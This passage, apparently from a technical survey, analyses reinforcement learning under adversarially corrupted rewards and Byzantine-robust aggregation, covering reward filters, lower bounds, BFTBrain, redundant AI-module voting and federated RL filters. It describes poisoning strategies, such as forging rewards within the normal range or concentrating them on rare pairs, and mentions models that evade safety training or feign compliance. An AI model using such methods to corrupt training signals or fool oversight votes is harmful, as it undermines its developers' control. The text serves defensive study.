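Here σ is an upper bound on the standard deviation of honest rewards, m is the larger of σ and the upper bound on the average rewards, δ₁ is the allowed probability that a single estimate fails, and c is a constant. Maity and Mitra set c to about 100 in their experiments. With σ = m = 1 and ε = 1%, the limit never falls below 11, so it catches only extreme failures, and the trimmed mean does most of the filtering.

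A learner that doesn't know σ or m can replace both with a growing function of time, t^p. If m is 1,000 and p = 5, t^p exceeds m from step 4 onward. The limit is then very loose, but the proof still works because estimates rarely come close to it.

### Rewards along a single trajectory

A robot or a game-playing program can't sample states independently. It moves from one state to the next, so a few hundred consecutive steps may all come from one small part of the environment.

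Maity and Mitra handle this by using only every τ-th step. The spacing τ is the mixing time multiplied by about log₂(2T/δ), where T is the number of steps and δ is the allowed failure probability. The mixing time is roughly how many steps it takes before the learner's state no longer depends on where it started. With a mixing time of 10, a million steps and δ = 1%, the learner keeps one step in 280, or about 3,600 in total.

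The learner must also follow a fixed policy that tries every action in every state while collecting data. The guarantee therefore covers the accuracy of the final table, not the reward lost during training. The stored lists are useful only if the true averages stay the same. The adversary may change rewards but not the states the learner observes.

### The error that remains

For the 2024 algorithm, with probability at least 1 − δ, the largest error in the table after T rounds is at most the starting error divided by T, plus a term of order

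r̄·log T·√(log(SAT/δ)) / ((1−γ)^2.5·√T) + r̄·√ε/(1−γ)

S and A are again the numbers of states and actions, and r̄ is the largest possible honest reward. For unbounded rewards, m replaces r̄. Apart from its last term, the bound matches known rates for ordinary Q-learning on honest data.

The last term doesn't shrink with more training. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it equals 1 when r̄ = 1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1%. The sampling error falls to the same level after about 100,000 rounds, and further training then helps little. Halving the remaining error would require cutting the share of forged rewards to a quarter. The abstract of the 2024 paper describes this error as proportional to ε, but the theorem gives √ε, which is ten times as large when ε is 1%.

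The table omits constants, logarithms and the effect of the starting error.

| Result | How data arrive | Error that shrinks | Error that remains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 algorithm | Every pair in every round | r̄/((1−γ)^2.5·√T) | r̄·√ε/(1−γ) |
| 2026, with σ and m known | One independent pair per step | m/(λ^1.5·(1−γ)^2.5·√T) | m·√ε/(λ(1−γ)) |
| 2026, with σ and m unknown | One independent pair per step | m^(1+1/(2p))/(λ^1.5·(1−γ)^2.5·√T) | σ·√ε/(λ(1−γ)) |
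| 2026, single trajectory | One pair per step along a path | √τ times the row above | σ·√ε/(λ(1−γ)) |
| Lower bound for any algorithm | Every pair in every round | None | σ·√ε/(1−γ) |

The √ε factor comes from forged rewards that look like honest outliers. If honest rewards have standard deviation σ, up to a fraction ε of them can fall about σ/√ε below the average, which is 10σ for ε = 1%. Forging a fraction ε of the rewards at that distance moves the average by about ε·σ/√ε = σ√ε.

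Maity and Mitra sketch the proof of the lower bound in their conference slides, using an environment with one state and one action. For example, suppose that 98% of the observed rewards are 0, 1% are +10 and 1% are −10. If the −10s are forged, the honest rewards average about 0.1 with a standard deviation of about 1. If the +10s are forged, they average about −0.1 with the same standard deviation. The observed rewards are identical in both cases, so the learner's estimate is off by at least 0.1 = σ√ε in one of them. The same reward recurs at every step, so with γ = 0.9 the error in the table entry is at least 1. The general theorem states that for any algorithm and any amount of data, some environment and adversary produce an error of this order with probability at least 1/4.

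The same construction works for any ε below one half and gives an error of σ·√(ε/(1 − 2ε)). This is 0.1σ for ε = 1%, 0.7σ for 25% and about 5σ for 49%, and grows without limit as ε approaches one half. Maity and Mitra (2026) state their guarantees for every ε below one half, but no error bound that is a fixed multiple of √ε can hold over that whole range. Their filter also fails under Huber contamination once ε exceeds 1/24, or about 4%, because it places at least a fraction 12ε of the values beyond each cut-off and the cut-offs then cross.

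The lower bound also depends on honest outliers. If honest rewards are known to lie between −r̄ and r̄, the learner can clip each reward to that range and take a plain average. Each forged reward then changes one entry by at most 2r̄, so the average is off by at most 2εr̄, or 0.02r̄ when ε is 1%. This calculation shows that bounded rewards avoid the error of order r̄√ε that Maity and Mitra conjectured to be unavoidable. They note that ignoring rewards outside a fixed range isn't guaranteed to work when honest rewards have no limit.

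The 2026 upper bounds have an extra factor of 1/λ that the lower bound lacks. With λ = 1%, this factor makes the guaranteed bound on the remaining error 100 times larger. Under Huber contamination, each reward is corrupted with the same probability regardless of the state and action, so the adversary can't concentrate corrupted rewards on the rarest pair, although Maity and Mitra suggest that this pair is the easiest to poison. Each long list of rewards therefore contains about the same corrupted fraction, and the extra factor may be an artifact of the proof.

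The constants are also large. If average rewards lie between −1 and 1 and σ = 1, an error bound of 100·√ε on each estimated reward is better than always guessing 0 only when ε is below 0.01%. In simulations on four small environments, including a grid world and a taxi task, the filtered versions came close to the correct table, while ordinary Q-learning made large errors. The method probably works better than its guarantee suggests, but this evidence comes from toy tasks.

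### Stored data and the dimension of the problem

An adversary with access to a finished dataset can choose which records to change, so it can concentrate its changes on a rare state-action pair. In *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) let the adversary inspect all N records and replace any εN of them. They proved that the unavoidable loss is of order d·H·ε, where H is the number of steps in an episode and d is the number of features that describe a state and action. If values are stored in a plain table, d is the number of state-action pairs.

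If 10,000 records cover 100 state-action pairs, at least one pair has no more than 100 records. With ε = 0.1%, the adversary can forge ten of them, or 10% of that pair's data. With ε = 0.5%, it can forge half, and no estimator can recover that pair's reward.

The adversary can turn this into a loss by raising the rare pair's average reward by d·ε, which is 0.1 in the first case. If a rival pair's observed average is halfway between the rare pair's true and inflated averages, the learner can't tell which of the two pairs is better. Whichever it chooses, it loses 0.05 in reward per step in one of the two possible environments. The argument works even if the adversary changes only rewards and knows only how often each pair tends to appear in the data. The learner can't avoid this loss by planning its data collection in advance, because some pair will always be the rarest.

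In many robust statistics problems, by contrast, the achievable error doesn't grow with the dimension. It does in reinforcement learning because the learner has to estimate many separate averages from one pool of data, and the adversary can concentrate all its corruption on one of them. Once d reaches 1/ε, no useful worst-case guarantee is possible.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues also give an algorithm that nearly matches the lower bound. It works backwards from the last step of an episode and fits the value of each action with robust regression. In a table, if every state-action pair has at least a share ξ of the data, the loss is of order (σ + H)·H²·ε/ξ. With evenly spread data, ξ is 1/d, so the loss grows with d·ε, as in the lower bound, but with extra factors of H. The loss grows with ε instead of √ε here because they assume the noise has few extreme values.

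### When the learner does not know ε

Maity and Mitra's filters use ε to set their cut-offs. A learner that doesn't know ε can use an upper bound instead, and the guarantee then holds with that bound in place of ε. If the learner assumes 4% and the true value is 1%, the remaining error in its guarantee is twice what it would be if it had used 1%. Even with no corruption, the guarantee still includes the error term for 4%. Maity and Mitra describe finding an algorithm that needs to know neither ε nor λ as an open problem.

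With stored data, whether the learner needs to know the corrupted fraction ε depends on coverage. If the data cover every state and action well, the algorithm of Zhang, Chen and colleagues doesn't need ε, provided its regression routine doesn't either. If coverage is poor, the learner has to be pessimistic and subtract an allowance from the value of actions with little data, and it needs ε to set that allowance.

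Zhang, Chen and colleagues proved that no algorithm can avoid this. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 records concern arm 1, all with a reward of 1, and the other 9,900 concern arm 2, with an average reward of 0.5. Arm 1 may be better, but if the adversary can forge 1% of the records, all 100 may be false and arm 1 may be worth 0. A learner guaranteed to find the best arm given enough honest data has to choose arm 1, and it loses 0.5 per round if the records are forged. Always refusing arm 1 loses 0.5 per round if they are honest. The learner faces the same choice with a larger dataset in the same proportions.

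An online learner can avoid this problem by trying both arms equally often. If the adversary can forge only 1% of all rewards, at most 2% of those for arm 1 are false, and the learner can estimate that arm's value accurately. Zhang, Chen and colleagues cite an online algorithm that tolerates an unknown constant ε in this way, but it needs a second policy that already explores the environment well. Without such a policy, the best online method they knew of could tolerate only a corrupted share of order 1/√T over T steps, or about 0.1% for a million steps.

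Maity and Mitra cite a 2019 result by Kapoor and colleagues that a bandit learner's regret over T rounds must be at least of order ε·T under Huber contamination, where each reward is corrupted with probability ε. If ε is constant, even a good online learner's regret therefore grows at least linearly with T.

### Forgeries within the normal range

A filter based on cut-offs limits the harm from each forged reward without identifying which rewards are forged. A forged reward of −1,000 does no more damage than one at the lower cut-off. A sensible adversary therefore forges rewards within the normal range, which the filter leaves unchanged.

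The chatbot's rewards are only +1 and −1, so a forged reward can't be recognized by its value. With an assumed corruption rate of 2%, the 2024 filter puts its cut-offs near the 16th and 84th percentiles. About a fifth of the honest replies to compliments are −1, so the cut-offs fall at −1 and +1, and the filter changes nothing. If 2% of users are hostile and answer every compliment with anger, the average reward for compliments falls from 0.6 to 0.568, the same as without a filter.

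A stricter filter can give worse results. If the learner expects 5% corruption, the cut-offs move to about the 40th and 60th percentiles. For either opener, both cut-offs are then +1, so the filter counts every angry reply as a thank-you. Both averages become 1, and the learner can no longer tell whether compliments or plain greetings work better.

An adversary can also do damage by removing rewards. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2023) proves a lower bound using a tree-shaped environment in which almost every action gives a reward of 0. One leaf occasionally gives a reward, and another does so twice as often. The adversary replaces every reward from the better leaf with 0. Each leaf accounts for only a small part of the data, so the adversary needs few changes, and the forged value is the most common reward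 in the dataset.

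## Agreeing on a reward when some reporters lie

A forged reward within the normal range looks like an honest one, so a learner with a single source can't filter it out. If several sources report on the same event, the learner can compare their reports. A trusted learner that receives every report needs 2f + 1 sources to outvote f faulty ones (see the section on corrupt states). But some systems spread the learning over several machines that each keep a copy of the policy, and no machine can rely on the others being honest. A faulty source can then send different rewards to different machines, and if the machines learn from them, their copies of the policy diverge.

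Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, turned this problem into a story about an army. A commanding general sends an order to several lieutenants. Any of the generals may be a traitor, including the commander. They need a protocol that meets two conditions whatever the traitors do:

- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order that the commander sent.

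For rewards, the commander is a source, such as a rater, and the lieutenants are the machines that learn from its reports.

### Why three participants cannot tolerate one liar

Suppose a rater sends a vote of 1 or 0 to two machines, X and Y, which then report to each other what they received. One of the three may be faulty.

If the rater is honest and sends 1 to both machines, a faulty Y can report to X that it received 0. X has to use 1, because the honest rater sent it.

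If the rater is faulty, it can send 1 to X and 0 to Y. Y honestly reports to X that it received 0. X has the same messages as before, 1 from the rater and 0 from Y, so it can't distinguish the two situations and must use 1 again. By the same reasoning, Y must use the 0 it received from the rater. The two honest machines use different rewards, which breaks the first condition.

Further questions don't help if the liar keeps its answers consistent. Lamport and colleagues warn that informal arguments about such protocols have often led to false conclusions, and refer to a formal proof in Pease, Shostak and Lamport's *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980). Lamport recalls that before that paper, people generally assumed three processors could tolerate one fault.

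The impossibility result for three participants extends to larger groups. Suppose some protocol let six participants tolerate two liars. Three participants could then run it by each playing two of the six parts. One liar among the three would control only two parts, so the protocol would still work. But three participants can't tolerate one liar, so the protocol for six can't exist. The same argument rules out any protocol for 3f or fewer participants with f liars, as long as there are at least three participants. The minimum number of participants is therefore n = 3f + 1.

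Approximate agreement is just as hard. If a protocol for three participants could keep the machines' rewards within 0.1 of each other, and within 0.1 of the rater's vote when the rater is honest, the machines could use it to agree exactly on a vote of 0 or 1. A machine with a reward of 0.1 or less would choose 0, and one with a reward of 0.9 or more would choose 1. A machine with a reward in between would copy the other's choice, or choose 0 if the other's reward was also in between. Two honest machines could never choose opposite votes, because their rewards would differ by at most 0.1. The protocol would therefore solve the exact problem, which is impossible.

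### How four participants manage it

With a third machine, Z, the rater sends its vote to all three machines. Each machine forwards the vote it received to the other two, then takes the majority of the three values it holds.

If the rater is honest and sends 1 but Z is faulty, X holds a 1 from the rater, a 1 from Y and whatever value Z sends, so the majority is 1. The same is true for Y. If the rater is faulty and sends 1 to X and Y but 0 to Z, all three machines are honest and pass on what they received. Each then holds 1, 1 and 0, and uses 1.

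With more liars, the machines must also check what each one claims to have heard from the others, which takes f + 1 rounds of messages for f liars. Lamport and colleagues cite a proof that no protocol can always finish in fewer. With n participants, the last round of their protocol takes (n − 1)(n − 2)…(n − f − 1) messages, which is 6 for one liar among four, 120 for two among seven and 3,024 for three among ten. They note that combining messages would reduce the number.

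### Signatures, deadlines and a trusted aggregator

The liar in the three-party example succeeds because nobody can prove what the rater sent. If the rater signs each vote and nobody can forge its signature, three participants are enough to tolerate one liar. A faulty Y can't claim to have received a 0 that the rater never signed. If the rater sends X a signed 1 and Y a signed 0, both machines learn that it lied when they exchange votes. They can then apply the same fallback rule, such as using 0.

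A signature shows who sent a report, but the reward it reports may still be false. An old report's signature also stays valid, so an attacker could submit a signed thank-you from last week as today's reward. Lamport and colleagues prevent this by adding a sequence number to each message.

With signatures, their protocol works for any number of liars, but it only ensures that everyone holds the same value from one sender. Combining several participants' reports into a value that an honest participant supports requires more honest reporters than liars, just as a single learner needs more honest rewards than forged ones. Pease and colleagues therefore require 2f + 1 participants to tolerate f liars with signatures. In *Resource-Competitive Sybil Defenses*, Gupta, Saia and Young (2019) also rely on a signature-based protocol that works when fewer than half the participants are faulty.

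All these protocols rely on machines being able to detect missing messages, which requires a known limit on delivery times and roughly synchronised clocks. Without these, a machine can't tell whether a silent participant is faulty or slow, so it can't wait for more than n − f participants before deciding. With n = 3 and f = 1, each decision needs only two participants. While the network delays messages between X and Y, the liar can support a reward of 1 with X and a reward of 0 with Y, so X and Y decide differently. With n = 4, each decision needs three participants. Any two groups of three share at least two members, at least one of whom is honest and won't support both values. The minimum is therefore 3f + 1 again, even with signatures.

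A trusted aggregator avoids the problem of conflicting reports because it alone receives them. It needs 2f + 1 sources if it can set a deadline. If it has to decide after n − f reports, up to f of those may be false, so n − f must be at least 2f + 1, which again means n must be at least 3f + 1. But every machine now depends on the aggregator, and the protocol doesn't protect them if the aggregator lies.

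| Setting | Participants needed for f liars |
| --- | --- |
| Machines agree without signatures, with deadlines | 3f + 1 |
| Machines agree on one sender's signed report, with deadlines | Any number |
| Machines combine signed reports, with deadlines | 2f + 1 |
| Machines combine signed reports, without deadlines | 3f + 1 |
| A trusted aggregator combines reports, with a deadline | 2f + 1 |
| A trusted aggregator combines reports, without a deadline | 3f + 1 |

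### The same reward is not always a good reward

In the example with a faulty rater and three honest machines, all three machines used a reward of 1, and would have done so even if the user had hated the chatbot's answer. The protocol achieved agreement, meaning that all honest machines hold the same value, but validity also requires that the value be a good one. Lamport and colleagues recommend using several input devices for important data, because their protocol can't correct a device that supplies meaningless values.

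In their full method, each source first sends its report through the agreement protocol, so that all honest machines hold the same list of reports. Each machine then applies the same rule to the list, such as taking the majority or the median.

Suppose two honest sources report rewards of 0.6 and 0.8 for the same answer, and a third source lies. The median of the three reports stays between 0.6 and 0.8. It could exceed 0.8 only if at least two reports did, and only the liar's report can. But the liar can still set the median anywhere in that range. A report of 0 makes the median 0.6, a report of 1 makes it 0.8, and a report of 0.73 makes it 0.73. With f liars among 2f + 1 sources, the median also stays within the range of the honest reports, because moving it outside that range would take f + 1 false reports.

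This guarantee covers only validity. If the liar reports 0 to X and 1 to Y, and the machines skip the agreement protocol, X calculates 0.6 and Y calculates 0.8. Both values are within the honest range, but the two copies of the policy learn from different rewards.

Keeping the reward within the honest range may also not be enough to learn the right policy. In the chatbot example, the average reward is 0.6 for compliments and 0.5 for plain greetings. Suppose one honest source always reports 0.1 too much and the other 0.1 too little, so they report 0.7 and 0.5 for compliments and 0.6 and 0.4 for greetings. If a liar always reports 0 for compliments and 1 for greetings, the medians are 0.5 and 0.6. The learner then prefers greetings, although every reward it used was within the honest range. With symmetrical errors like these, the liar can reverse the order whenever the honest sources differ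 by more than the gap between the two actions' average rewards.

Lamport and colleagues argue that a few traitors can sway a majority vote only when the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, in which case neither decision is bad. This argument is reasonable for a single decision, but a learner makes many close comparisons, and a liar can push all of them in the same direction.

With more honest sources, a liar has less room to move the median. If one of seven sources lies, the median always falls between the third- and fourth-smallest of the six honest reports. The median is simple to use here because a reward is a single number, whereas the gradients discussed in the next section are long lists of numbers.

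### BFTBrain

*BFTBrain* (Wu, Loo and colleagues, 2024) used these methods to protect the rewards of a working reinforcement learning system. BFTBrain runs a replicated service, in which several servers, or nodes, process the same requests in the same order so that the service survives if some of them fail. It has n = 3f + 1 nodes, which sign their messages, and the network does not guarantee a delivery time until it stabilizes.

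Many protocols can keep such nodes in agreement, and which one is fastest depends on conditions. In Wu and colleagues' tests with 13 nodes that all responded, the Zyzzyva protocol handled about 10,700 requests per second, compared with 8,000 for CheapBFT. When four nodes stopped responding, Zyzzyva fell to 1,900 and CheapBFT rose to 10,000. BFTBrain therefore treats the choice among six protocols as a bandit problem, in which the protocols are the arms and the reward is the number of requests processed per second. The learner also receives data on current conditions, such as request size and the number of messages arriving from other nodes.

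A single learner could be faulty, so every node runs its own. The learners start with the same random seed and use the same training procedure, so those that train on the same data choose the same protocol. Faulty nodes can report any reward and any conditions.

BFTBrain works in epochs, each of which lasts until the service has processed a fixed number of blocks of requests. In each epoch, it gathers and combines the reports as follows:

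1. Each node measures the performance of the previous epoch, estimates the conditions in the next one and sends both to the other nodes.
2. A leader collects 2f + 1 reports and proposes them as the data for this epoch.
3. The nodes run a separate agreement protocol on the proposed set, so all honest nodes accept the same reports.
4. Each node takes the median of every quantity in the set, adds the result to its training data and retrains its model.
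5. The model predicts the performance of the six protocols, and the node switches to the one with the best prediction.

The leader can't wait for more than 2f + 1 reports, because f nodes may never answer. Up to f of those reports may be false, so at least f + 1 are honest, and the median is between two honest measurements.

This works only if the honest nodes report their own measurements. A faulty leader can exclude up to f honest nodes from the service's work, and these have to copy its current state from the others. If they also copied performance figures, they might repeat a liar's numbers, so BFTBrain has them report nothing. If the f faulty nodes also refuse to report, only f + 1 reports may remain. The nodes then keep the current protocol for another epoch and start replacing the leaders responsible. Wu and colleagues argue that a full set of reports becomes available within f consecutive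 epochs. With f = 4 and an average epoch of 1.3 seconds, this would take about five seconds.

A faulty leader also has some control over the result because it can choose which honest reports to include. With 13 nodes, of which four lie, it needs only five of the nine honest reports. If it includes the lowest honest report and all four liars report even lower values, that honest report becomes the median. If the median covered all 13 reports, the liars could push it no lower than the third-lowest honest one.

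### How BFTBrain performed under attack

Wu and colleagues tested BFTBrain with 13 nodes, four of them faulty, while conditions changed every half hour. In a mild attack, the faulty nodes multiplied the reported throughput of one protocol by 2.5. In a severe attack, they replaced every reward and every description of conditions with random numbers up to five times the largest true value. BFTBrain processed 0.7% fewer requests under the mild attack and 0.5% fewer under the severe one.

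ADAPT, an earlier system that also learns which protocol to use, lost 12% under the mild attack and 55% under the severe one. BFTBrain processed 154% more requests than ADAPT in the severe case, compared with 14% more without an attack. But the comparison is unequal because ADAPT relies on a single node to collect the data and train the model. In the test this node was the attacker, so it could falsify all of ADAPT's data, while the attackers in BFTBrain controlled four of the 13 reports. The 55% loss also comes from an attack designed to make ADAPT choose the worst protocol each time. The results show the danger of an untrusted collector, but not that BFTBrain's learning method is better at resisting the same false data.

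The attackers in BFTBrain reported random or inflated numbers, not numbers chosen to exploit the median. Choosing them that way might do more damage, though probably not much more in this system. The nodes all measure the same service, so their honest reports should vary much less than human ratings do, which leaves liars little room to shift the median.

Faulty nodes can also influence the reward without lying about it. If they stop responding whenever Zyzzyva is running, its throughput falls, and every honest node correctly reports the drop. The learner will then avoid Zyzzyva, which is sensible while the attack lasts. But this gives the attackers some control over the learner's choices, and no rule for combining reports can remove it.

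### A proposal for redundant AI modules

In *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, deVadoss and Artzt (2025) propose applying the 3f + 1 rule to AI systems. They argue that developers can't make any single model fully reliable, because attackers can bypass its safety training, formal verification doesn't scale to large models, and a model may only pretend to follow its rules. They therefore recommend that a system run several models, or modules, on the same input and act only when enough of them agree. To tolerate one faulty module, a system would need four modules, at least three of which would have to approve each decision.

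Engineers have long used similar designs. The Space Shuttle had four computers that ran the same flight software and could vote out one that disagreed. A fifth ran independently written software as a backup. deVadoss and Artzt suggest similar designs for self-driving cars, chatbots and groups of robots. Developers could also use several reward models or verifiers, instead of one, to score a language model's answers.

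The proposal doesn't always need 3f + 1 modules. In one version that deVadoss and Artzt describe, a separate component collects the outputs and counts the votes. If this component is trustworthy and can set a deadline, 2f + 1 modules are enough, so three can tolerate one fault. A fourth module is useful when the modules have to reach agreement among themselves, or when the vote can't wait for a slow one. Using fewer modules matters because each one may be a large and expensive model.

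The proof behind the rule covers only agreement among modules. deVadoss and Artzt say that consensus assures a correct outcome as long as most modules are correct, but the protocol cannot make them correct. In their car example, four modules identify an object as a plastic bag, one identifies it as a person, and the car drives on. With the same votes, it would drive on even if the object were a person. They acknowledge that modules with a shared bias or a flawed objective could consistently agree on a bad decision. The vote improves safety only if the modules' faults do not coincide, no attacker controls more modules than the rule allows for, and honest modules give matching answers.

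### Faults that coincide

Tolerating up to f faults is useful only if a single cause is unlikely to produce more than f. Suppose four modules are each wrong on 1% of inputs. If their errors are independent, two or more are wrong together on about 0.06% of inputs. If half of each module's errors come from a flaw shared by all four, all four are wrong together on 0.5% of inputs, and voting can't correct those errors.

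In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether people who work separately make independent errors. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program, from the same specification, that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students weren't allowed to discuss the task with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million further tests and compared the results with those of a separate, heavily tested program.

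Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst gave correct results on 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. Given the individual failure rates, independent failures would have produced only about 127 such tests. In two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Some pairs of programs were far from independent. One program from the University of California, Irvine failed on only 97 tests, and a program from the University of Virginia also failed on 94 of them. If their failures were independent, we would expect about 0.2 joint failures. A second Virginia program also failed on 94 of the 97. A majority vote among these three would have failed on at least 94 tests, so it would have been hardly any better than the Irvine program alone.

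Knight and Leveson found that the students' mistakes came from misunderstanding the same difficult parts of the task. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle they form. The angle can be 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when precision is limited. The specification did not cause these mistakes.

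A vote among all 27 programs in the experiment would still have had a correct majority on every test, because no more than eight failed on the same one. Knight and Leveson concluded that voting may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts. They also noted that their result came from one small task and might not apply to others.

*Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) notes that language models have revived interest in this approach by making it easy to write many versions of a program. Those versions aren't necessarily independent, however. deVadoss and Artzt recommend modules with different designs, training data and suppliers, but admit that the guarantee fails if more than f modules share a flaw. Knight and Leveson's students worked at two universities and wrote quite different programs, yet still made the same mistakes. A developer would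 therefore have to measure how often the modules fail together, preferably on difficult inputs, instead of assuming that different origins make them independent.

### One attacker with many identities

A limit on the number of liars also assumes that each participant counts once. Suppose a system takes the median of votes from 70 honest users, but anyone can open an account. A single attacker who opens 71 accounts controls the median. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) named this kind of attack and proved that a large system can't reliably prevent it without a central authority that vouches for identities, except under unrealistic assumptions.

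Without such an authority, a system can require each participant to do something that takes resources, such as solving a computing puzzle. An attacker with ten times the resources of the weakest honest participant can still pass for ten participants. The system must also test everyone at the same time, because otherwise the attacker can solve one puzzle after another and add identities without limit. Having existing members vouch for new ones doesn't solve the problem, because if each newcomer needs the support of five members, five dishonest members can admit as many false identities as they like.

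The more identities each attacker controls, the fewer attackers a system can tolerate. If a protocol tolerates faults in a third of its identities and each attacker controls ten, it can tolerate about one attacker for every 30 identities.

Gupta and colleagues designed protocols that require computing work for each identity and require more of it during an attack. Their more efficient protocol keeps the attacker's share of identities below one half, with high probability, if the attacker has at most 1/18 of the total computing power. Apart from the work ordinarily needed to join, the work honest participants must do grows with the square root of the work the attacker does. In a system that collects votes from people, though, the limit on an attacker would still depend on computing power, and a company with a data centre may have far more of that than an honest user with a phone.

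*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes certification by a trusted authority as the most common solution and the only one that could eliminate the attack completely. In practice, somebody has to check by hand or in person that nobody gets two certificates, which is slow and expensive for a large system.

BFTBrain avoids the problem because it has a fixed set of nodes. An operator who installs four AI modules also knows how many there are, but may not know which underlying model each one uses. If three of the four are services from different companies that use the same model, anyone who can manipulate that model controls three votes.

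### Honest reports that differ

Voting on exact values works only if honest participants report the same value. Computers that run the same program on the same input normally do, but separately written programs may not. In an earlier version of Knight and Leveson's experiment, programs did equivalent calculations in different orders and got slightly different numbers, so correct programs appeared to have failed. Knight and Leveson therefore gave all their students the same function for comparing numbers to limited precision.

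The problem is much greater for language models, because a question can have many good answers. If three honest modules give three differently worded answers and the fourth is faulty, no two answers match, and a vote that requires exact matches produces no result. deVadoss and Artzt suggest reducing the outputs to a small set of options before the vote, such as "brake" or "continue". Honest modules are then more likely to agree, but the reduction discards details that may matter. A verifier that only accepts or rejects an answer fits this scheme well. Reward models that give numerical scores can use the median instead, but a liar can choose any result within the range that the honest scores allow.

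Disagreement also isn't reliable evidence of a fault. deVadoss and Artzt propose isolating or restarting a module that the others often outvote. If only one module can detect a certain danger, this rule may remove the module that the system needs most. They also discuss the opposite policy, in which a single alarm stops an action. That would protect a lone honest module, but it would also let a single faulty one stop the system at any time.

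## Learning from many agents when some send false data

The nodes of BFTBrain all measure the same service, so they can exchange rewards and take the median. Agents that learn in separate places can't do this because they observe different events. *Fault-Tolerant Federated Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (Fan, Ma and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of hospitals that want to train one treatment policy but are not allowed to share patients' records. Each hospital could try the policy on its own patients and send a central server only what it has learned. Researchers call this federated reinforcement learning.

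An agent usually sends a gradient. A neural-network policy has a long list of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and the gradient is a list of the same length that gives the direction in which to change them to raise the expected reward. To estimate the gradient, an agent runs the current policy for a batch of complete episodes, called trajectories. For each trajectory, it computes the parameter change that would make the actions it took more likely and multiplies that change by the trajectory's total reward, then averages the results over the batch. If an adversary reverses the sign of all the rewards, the estimated gradient points in the opposite direction.

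The server receives neither the rewards nor the trajectories, so it can't distinguish an agent with poisoned rewards from one that sends a fabricated gradient. Researchers therefore treat both as Byzantine. As before, f of the n agents are faulty, a fraction ε = f/n.

### Two standard filters

A single extreme gradient can move a plain average to any value, just as a single forged reward can. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that no fixed weighting of the gradients tolerates even one faulty agent, because that agent can send a gradient large enough to outweigh the rest, however small its weight.

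Krum selects one gradient from where the gradients are most tightly clustered. If up to f of the n agents may be faulty, the server adds up the squared distances from each gradient to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and uses the gradient with the lowest total. Krum requires n ≥ 2f + 3, so ten agents may include three faulty ones. In that case, the server measures the distances to each gradient's five nearest neighbours. At most two neighbours of a false gradient can also be false, so it gets a low total only if it is close to at least three honest gradients.

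Krum uses one gradient and ignores the other nine, so the noise doesn't average out. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) restates the condition under which Blanchard and colleagues proved Krum safe. For n = 10 and f = 3, the variance of an honest gradient must be less than 1/83 of the squared length of the true gradient, which allows a typical error of about 11% of that length. The true gradient shrinks towards zero as the policy approaches an optimum. If the noise doesn't shrink with it, the condition eventually fails. MultiKrum, a variant that averages several of the best-scoring gradients, is the subject of *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026).

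The other standard filter, which Yin and colleagues proposed in 2018, is the trimmed mean. For each parameter, it drops the f highest and f lowest values and averages the rest, so n must be at least 2f + 1.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine-Robust Online and Offline Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, give the error of this trimmed mean for a single average reward. If each agent has b rewards with standard deviation σ, the error is of order

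(σ/√b) · (1/√n + ε)

ignoring logarithms. With 100 agents, 100 rewards each, σ = 1 and ε = 10%, this is 0.02. If an adversary could instead corrupt any 10% of the same 10,000 rewards, and the server didn't know which agent supplied which reward, the error would be of order 0.11. Knowing the source helps because a faulty agent contributes only one average, and to escape trimming it has to place that average among the honest ones, which lie within about σ/√b of the truth. More data from each agent therefore reduces the error towards zero, even if the share of faulty agents stays the same. Maity and Mitra's single learner had no such remedy.

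### How FedPG-BR compares gradients

Fan and colleagues designed FedPG-BR for a trusted server and agents that each work in a separate copy of the same environment. In every round, the server sends out its policy, and each agent returns a gradient averaged over b trajectories. Different agents may be faulty in different rounds, so the server doesn't keep a record of their past behaviour.

The filter rests on the assumption that the gradient from any single honest trajectory is within a known distance σ of the true gradient. Two honest agents can then differ by at most 2σ. The server proceeds as follows:

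1. It lists every gradient that is within 2σ of more than half of all the gradients.
2. It averages the listed gradients and chooses the one nearest to that average as the centre.
3. It keeps every gradient within 2σ of the centre and averages those.

As long as fewer than half the agents are faulty, the list includes every honest gradient, and any false gradient on it is within 2σ of at least one honest gradient.

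The server first tries a smaller radius, because averages over many trajectories usually differ by much less than 2σ. With ten agents and 1,000 trajectories each, the smaller radius is about 0.33σ. If this leaves too few gradients, the server uses 2σ instead.

Fan and colleagues state that the filter never removes an honest gradient and that any false one it keeps is within 3σ of the truth. The rule as written doesn't quite ensure this. Suppose σ = 1 and the true value is 0, with six honest agents at 1, one at −1, and three faulty agents at 3, 3 and 1.22. All ten make the list and their average is 1.22, so the false gradient at 1.22 becomes the centre. The honest agent at −1 is 2.22 away, beyond the 2σ cutoff, so the server removes it. Everything the server keeps is still within 5σ of the truth, because the centre is always within 2σ of some honest gradient and so within 3σ of the truth.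 The theorem can probably be fixed by using larger constants, without changing the method.

### What the faulty agents cost

The guarantee concerns how many trajectories each agent must collect before the length of the true gradient falls to a target u. That number is of order

(n^(−2/3) + ε^(4/3)) / u^(10/3)

When ten honest agents learn together, each needs about 22% as many trajectories as an agent learning alone. If three of the ten are faulty, the figure rises to 42%. Adding more agents reduces the original 22% but not the 20 percentage points added by the faulty agents, so the figure never falls below 20% when 30% of the agents are faulty.

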